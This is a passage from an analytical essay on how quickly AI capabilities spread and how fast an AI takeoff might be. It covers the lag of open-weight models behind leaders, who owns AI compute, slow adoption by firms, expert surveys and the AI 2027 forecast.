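Open-weight models are a useful measure of how quickly AI spreads. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models and nobody can withdraw them.

Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones from January to May 2026. For each day, they found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier study found a lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

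Their rule makes it easier for open models to count as having caught up. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it had the higher score in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If they had required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

Other comparisons give similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models can attack computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results for computer security and for a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture.

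| Comparison | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, general index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, computer security, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The general lag doesn't seem to have grown much since May. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's later table. OpenAI had passed that score in March, a little over four months earlier. But that is the lag on the day of release, and the averages also include the days afterward, when the lag grows until a better open model appears.

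The true gap is probably larger than the general indexes suggest. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at computer security than the strongest closed American models.

A model several months behind the leader can still be powerful enough to do harm, which matters for the distributed account. In an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

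AI development is less balanced internationally. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though they can also rent chips, so this figure may understate what they use. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Staying within a year of the leaders evidently takes far fewer resources than leading. It might take more if the leaders stopped publishing research and selling access to their best models.

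### A four-month lag at ten times the pace

At today's pace, a four-month lead equals about 5 points on Epoch's index. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the leader's algorithms are about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. The follower can close that gap with 44 percent more chips.

Suppose that progress becomes ten times faster, as in the example from Chan and colleagues. If copying an advance still takes four months, the leader is ahead by 40 months of progress at today's pace, as long as the time from GPT-4's release to July 2026. The table compares this case with three others.

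| Situation | Leader's advantage, in months of today's progress | Leader's advantage in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace, four-month lag | 4 | 1.4-fold |
| Everyone ten times faster, but copying still takes four months | 40 | 39-fold |
| Everyone ten times faster, and copying takes 12 days | 4 | 1.4-fold |
| Only the leader becomes ten times faster, six months later | 58 | 200-fold |

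A follower can't realistically overcome a 39-fold disadvantage by buying more chips. Even if its stock grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does, it would need three years to make up the difference.

The outcome depends on why copying takes four months. The follower's own AI could help it work out what the leader did, but training models and building data centres are harder to speed up. The historical evidence is weak. Progress on the index sped up considerably in 2024. If copying had sped up equally, the lag would have shrunk afterwards, but it did not. However, the three-month average includes time before and after the change, so it can't show what happened to the lag when the pace increased.

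### Who owns the computers

Computing power is much more concentrated than the ability to build a good model. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024.

The owners of AI compute and the leading AI laboratories are mostly different companies. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its compute from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

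These figures put a rough limit on one kind of hardware overhang. If OpenAI made a sudden discovery and somehow rented every AI chip in the world, it would have seven to ten times as much compute as before. At its recent growth rate, the world's chip stock multiplies by that much in less than two years.

OpenAI would also have to persuade the owners, some of which compete with it, to give up their other customers and their own projects. Laboratories' dependence on their suppliers therefore supports the distributed account. A company that owns both the chips and a leading laboratory would have fewer people to persuade. Google is in that position, but its models have led only about 5 percent of the time since February 2024, and Meta's have never led. Epoch AI points out that both companies use much of their compute for other things, so their record doesn't show what either could do if it put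 all of it into one project.

### Models that the rankings miss

Epoch AI explains that a model needs scores on at least four tests to appear on the general index. Claude Mythos Preview had no score in the data used to count changes in the lead, although Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities without human help. Selected organisations were using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A model missing from the public ranking may therefore have already had a large effect, though the timing doesn't prove that Mythos found these vulnerabilities.

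Restricted release also makes the measured lag too short. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight developer matches it four months after it goes on sale. The public lag is four months, but the follower is seven months behind. Rival laboratories also have unreleased models, so the gap between them could be larger or smaller than the gap in their public scores.

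This weakness could get worse when the measurements matter most. A company has more reason to withhold a model that is very good at hacking or AI research. If one laboratory began to pull ahead, its internal models might improve faster than its competitors' while its public ones stayed level with theirs. Frequent changes in the lead are therefore better evidence about the recent past than about an explosion that had just begun.

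### Slower change in ordinary firms

AI spreads through the rest of the economy much more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published these figures in August 2026. At that rate, AI would take more than four years to reach half of all firms. The survey figure doesn't measure how much those firms use AI, since a firm that uses it to draft an occasional email counts the same as one that has automated a department.

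Adopting AI doesn't guarantee a matching rise in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research.

Coding activity rose as much as 2.8-fold, while releases rose 1.3-fold. If releases rise as a fixed power of coding activity, each doubling of activity brings only about 19 percent more releases. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and prepare it for users. Downloads may have lagged behind because having more programs doesn't by itself bring more users. The 2.8-fold rise is the highest figure in the study, so the gap between growth in coding and growth in releases may usually be smaller.

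These bottlenecks support the gradualist view that the slowest necessary step limits how fast the economy changes. They could persist even with much stronger AI. Chan and colleagues note that superhuman systems might not greatly speed up technological progress in general, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation would still take time.

But slow adoption undermines Christiano's reassurance that weaker AI will give people warning and practice before superintelligence arrives. If firms take years to adopt systems that laboratories replace every few months, the economy could still look fairly ordinary when AI research begins to accelerate, in which case output and employment figures would give little warning.

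AI laboratories avoid many of the delays that hold other firms back. They can use a better training method as soon as it works, without releasing it. Their staff also need little persuading to use AI. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month. A fast takeoff could therefore happen inside a laboratory while the wider economy changes slowly.

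The software findings still give reason not to measure progress by the amount of code written. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in code had the same effect on its research as extra coding had on software releases, research output would rise only about 1.7-fold. The true figure could be higher or lower, because research may depend less on polishing a product and more on experiments.

Slow adoption can also slow down a laboratory that needs more chips to keep accelerating, because customers who take longer to find uses for AI will take longer to provide the money for those chips. This matters much less if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

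## What expert surveys and forecasts show

No takeoff has happened yet, so researchers have no direct evidence of one, but they can ask people who know the field what they expect. Most surveys cover when human-level AI will arrive, and a few also cover what will happen afterwards.

### An even chance of an explosion

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the most recent survey. The questions about takeoff start from "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

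*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of three survey questions. One presents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. It asks respondents how likely they find this argument "to be broadly correct". The other two ask for the chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically after HLMI, and the chance that AI becomes vastly better than people at every profession. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets where the paper's 2024 preprint reports it.

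| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

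The medians do not show how widely respondents disagreed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 12 percent of respondents put the chance that the argument was right above 80 percent, 17 percent put it at 61 to 80, 21 percent at 41 to 60, 24 percent at 21 to 40, and 26 percent at 20 or below. Half of them therefore thought the argument more likely wrong than right, and the median could have dropped a category if a few respondents had answered differently.

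Researchers' answers about how fast AI would improve after HLMI hardly changed in seven years, although the expected date of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone. The round numbers suggest that many respondents gave rough impressions rather than calculated estimates.

The last question comes closest to measuring how long respondents expect takeoff to last. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that it would take two years or less, and a 40 percent chance that it would take more than 30 years or never finish. This forecast is surprisingly slow, because a machine that beats people at every task would probably already be far ahead of them at many.

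In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the 2023 survey full of contradictions and objects in particular to the answers about the first two years. Some of the contradictions are only apparent. A respondent can think that progress is unlikely to take off within two years but might within five. A respondent can also accept the argument that the loop *could* have this effect and still doubt that it will. It is harder to see why machines that do all research better and more cheaply than people would probably leave the pace of technology much the same for two years.

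The question also doesn't specify who would own the AI systems. A feedback loop running through thousands of firms would fit its wording as well as one inside a single laboratory, so the answers can't show whether researchers favour the intelligence explosion model or the distributed one.

### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than their date for HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't.

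The form of the question also affected the answers. People asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of arriving gave answers about 17 years away. When AI Impacts supplied the years and asked for the probabilities, the 50 percent date was 34 years away. Wording doesn't always matter so much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, three of four versions of a question about human extinction or something similar had median answers of 5 percent, and the fourth had a median of 10 percent.

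These effects make the takeoff answers hard to interpret. All the answers are conditional on HLMI, and respondents who seem to agree about the two years after it arrives may be imagining very different machines.

### Who answers

In an early poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. That estimate may reflect who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and this group was also the most likely to reply. Only 29 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

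AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at the chosen venues. For the survey published in September 2026, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10 percent), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. These respondents gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2042 and of machines doing every occupation by 2098.

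In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This reduces concern about response bias on known characteristics, but it doesn't show whether people with strong views about an intelligence explosion were more likely to reply. The latest survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to have used the newest systems, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

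The survey is also a poor guide to what researchers think after seeing AI agents at work. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code and long before Claude led a quarter of the company's research.

*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026) describes a more recent poll, from October 2026, in which the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. The poll defined recursive self-improvement loosely, as a system helping to create a better version that can continue the process with little human involvement. About 26 percent thought AI could already do this, 21 percent expected it within two years, and 3 percent said it would never happen. Only 6 percent thought superintelligence existed, so most of those who believed recursive improvement had begun didn't think it had led to superintelligence yet.

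The same poll is somewhat relevant to hardware overhang. Just over half the respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery, while 19 percent thought current methods were enough. Those answers don't show how much such a discovery would improve what existing chips can do. With 103 respondents, the margin of error on these figures is up to about ten percentage points, even if the sample was random.

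### Interviews with AI researchers

Interviews can show why people disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Two earlier interview studies had eight and five participants.

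Seventeen of the 25 participants expected AI to become very good at coding first, then take over more and more of AI research. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but in 16 interviews participants doubted that growth would be explosive because of technical limits. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad ones. Controlled tests of AI agents suggest a similar weakness.

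Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need new concepts. Company researchers may judge better because they see newer systems, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to take those jobs, and their employers depend on investors who want to hear that progress is fast. Academics have the opposite incentive. One participant said that raising the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split isn't complete, since Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, include several professors.

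The interviews also covered concentration, which the large surveys leave out. Twenty participants had a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought the outcome would depend on the company or the government. Participants mentioned the advantage over competitors as a reason for secrecy in 12 interviews, and the need for money as a reason to sell in ten. A few participants thought the knowledge would spread anyway, through departing staff, spying or rivals making the same discovery.

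These counts are a better guide to the range of arguments than to opinion across the profession. Ten participants came through personal contacts, including some made in a training programme for AI safety researchers, or through recommendations from other participants. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude helped sort participants' positions into categories.

### A panel of forecasters

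The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, called LEAP, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that this scenario was closest to reality. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

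An average answer of 23 percent for the rapid scenario is consistent with different expectations about 2030. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose that scenario, they would all expect a mixed picture, and none would expect a majority to choose it. The average would also be 23 percent if every expert saw a 23 percent chance that the whole panel would choose it, and so nearly a one-in-four chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

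The panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do, according to Portfolio. The experts forecast that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent. These forecasts cover how widely people will use AI, and either is compatible with a fast takeoff inside a laboratory.

In a pilot study, the institute and METR (2025) asked about the speed of progress more directly. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. People who disagree about when AI will reach some level of ability may still agree about what would follow. The sample was large enough to try out the method but too small to represent the field.

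### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, describes a much faster takeoff. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. AI Impacts asked about a later starting point, when machines can already do every task, yet its median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than people within the following two years.

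The AI Futures Project first estimates when AI will be able to take over coding by extending METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete until the tasks are long enough. In the project's update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that this length doubles about every 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated about every 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required length, at which AI must succeed 80 percent of the time, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

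As a simplified example of how such assumptions become dates, suppose AI initially completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Wait until AI completes one-year tasks | Wait until AI completes three-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.4 years | 7.3 years |
| 4.5 months | 4.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 4 months | 3.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 months, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |

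If the doubling time stays at four months, Kokotajlo's lower requirement brings automated coding forward by about six months. Assuming that doubling times get shorter brings it forward by more than a year. Both assumptions rest partly on judgement, because no measurement shows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, or whether the trend will speed up.

The interval between automated coding and superintelligence depends on different assumptions. *AI 2027* estimates how long the remaining research would take people working without AI, and then how much AI would speed it up. If people would need 20 years, an average speed-up of 25 times would cut this to just under ten months, a fivefold speed-up to four years, and a twofold one to ten years. A reader who expects experiments to hold up AI researchers can use the same method and get a slow takeoff. No company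 has reached the crucial level of speed-up, since Anthropic had not yet found a sustained doubling of its research pace.

The project moved its dates later after *AI 2027*, then moved them earlier again in early 2026 because progress in coding agents had been faster than it expected. Revising a forecast in response to new data is reasonable, but METR's trend is one of the main inputs to this forecast, so the forecast is not separate evidence that the trend will continue.

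Some of the project's assumptions can be tested within a year. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written by Epoch AI with the AI Futures Project and the forecasting site AI Digest, analyses people's predictions for 2025. The survey behind it is meant to track whether events are following something like the path in *AI 2027*. Yearly checks can show who predicts benchmarks and coding ability well, but a forecaster could get all of those right and still be wrong by decades about what happens once AI does the research.
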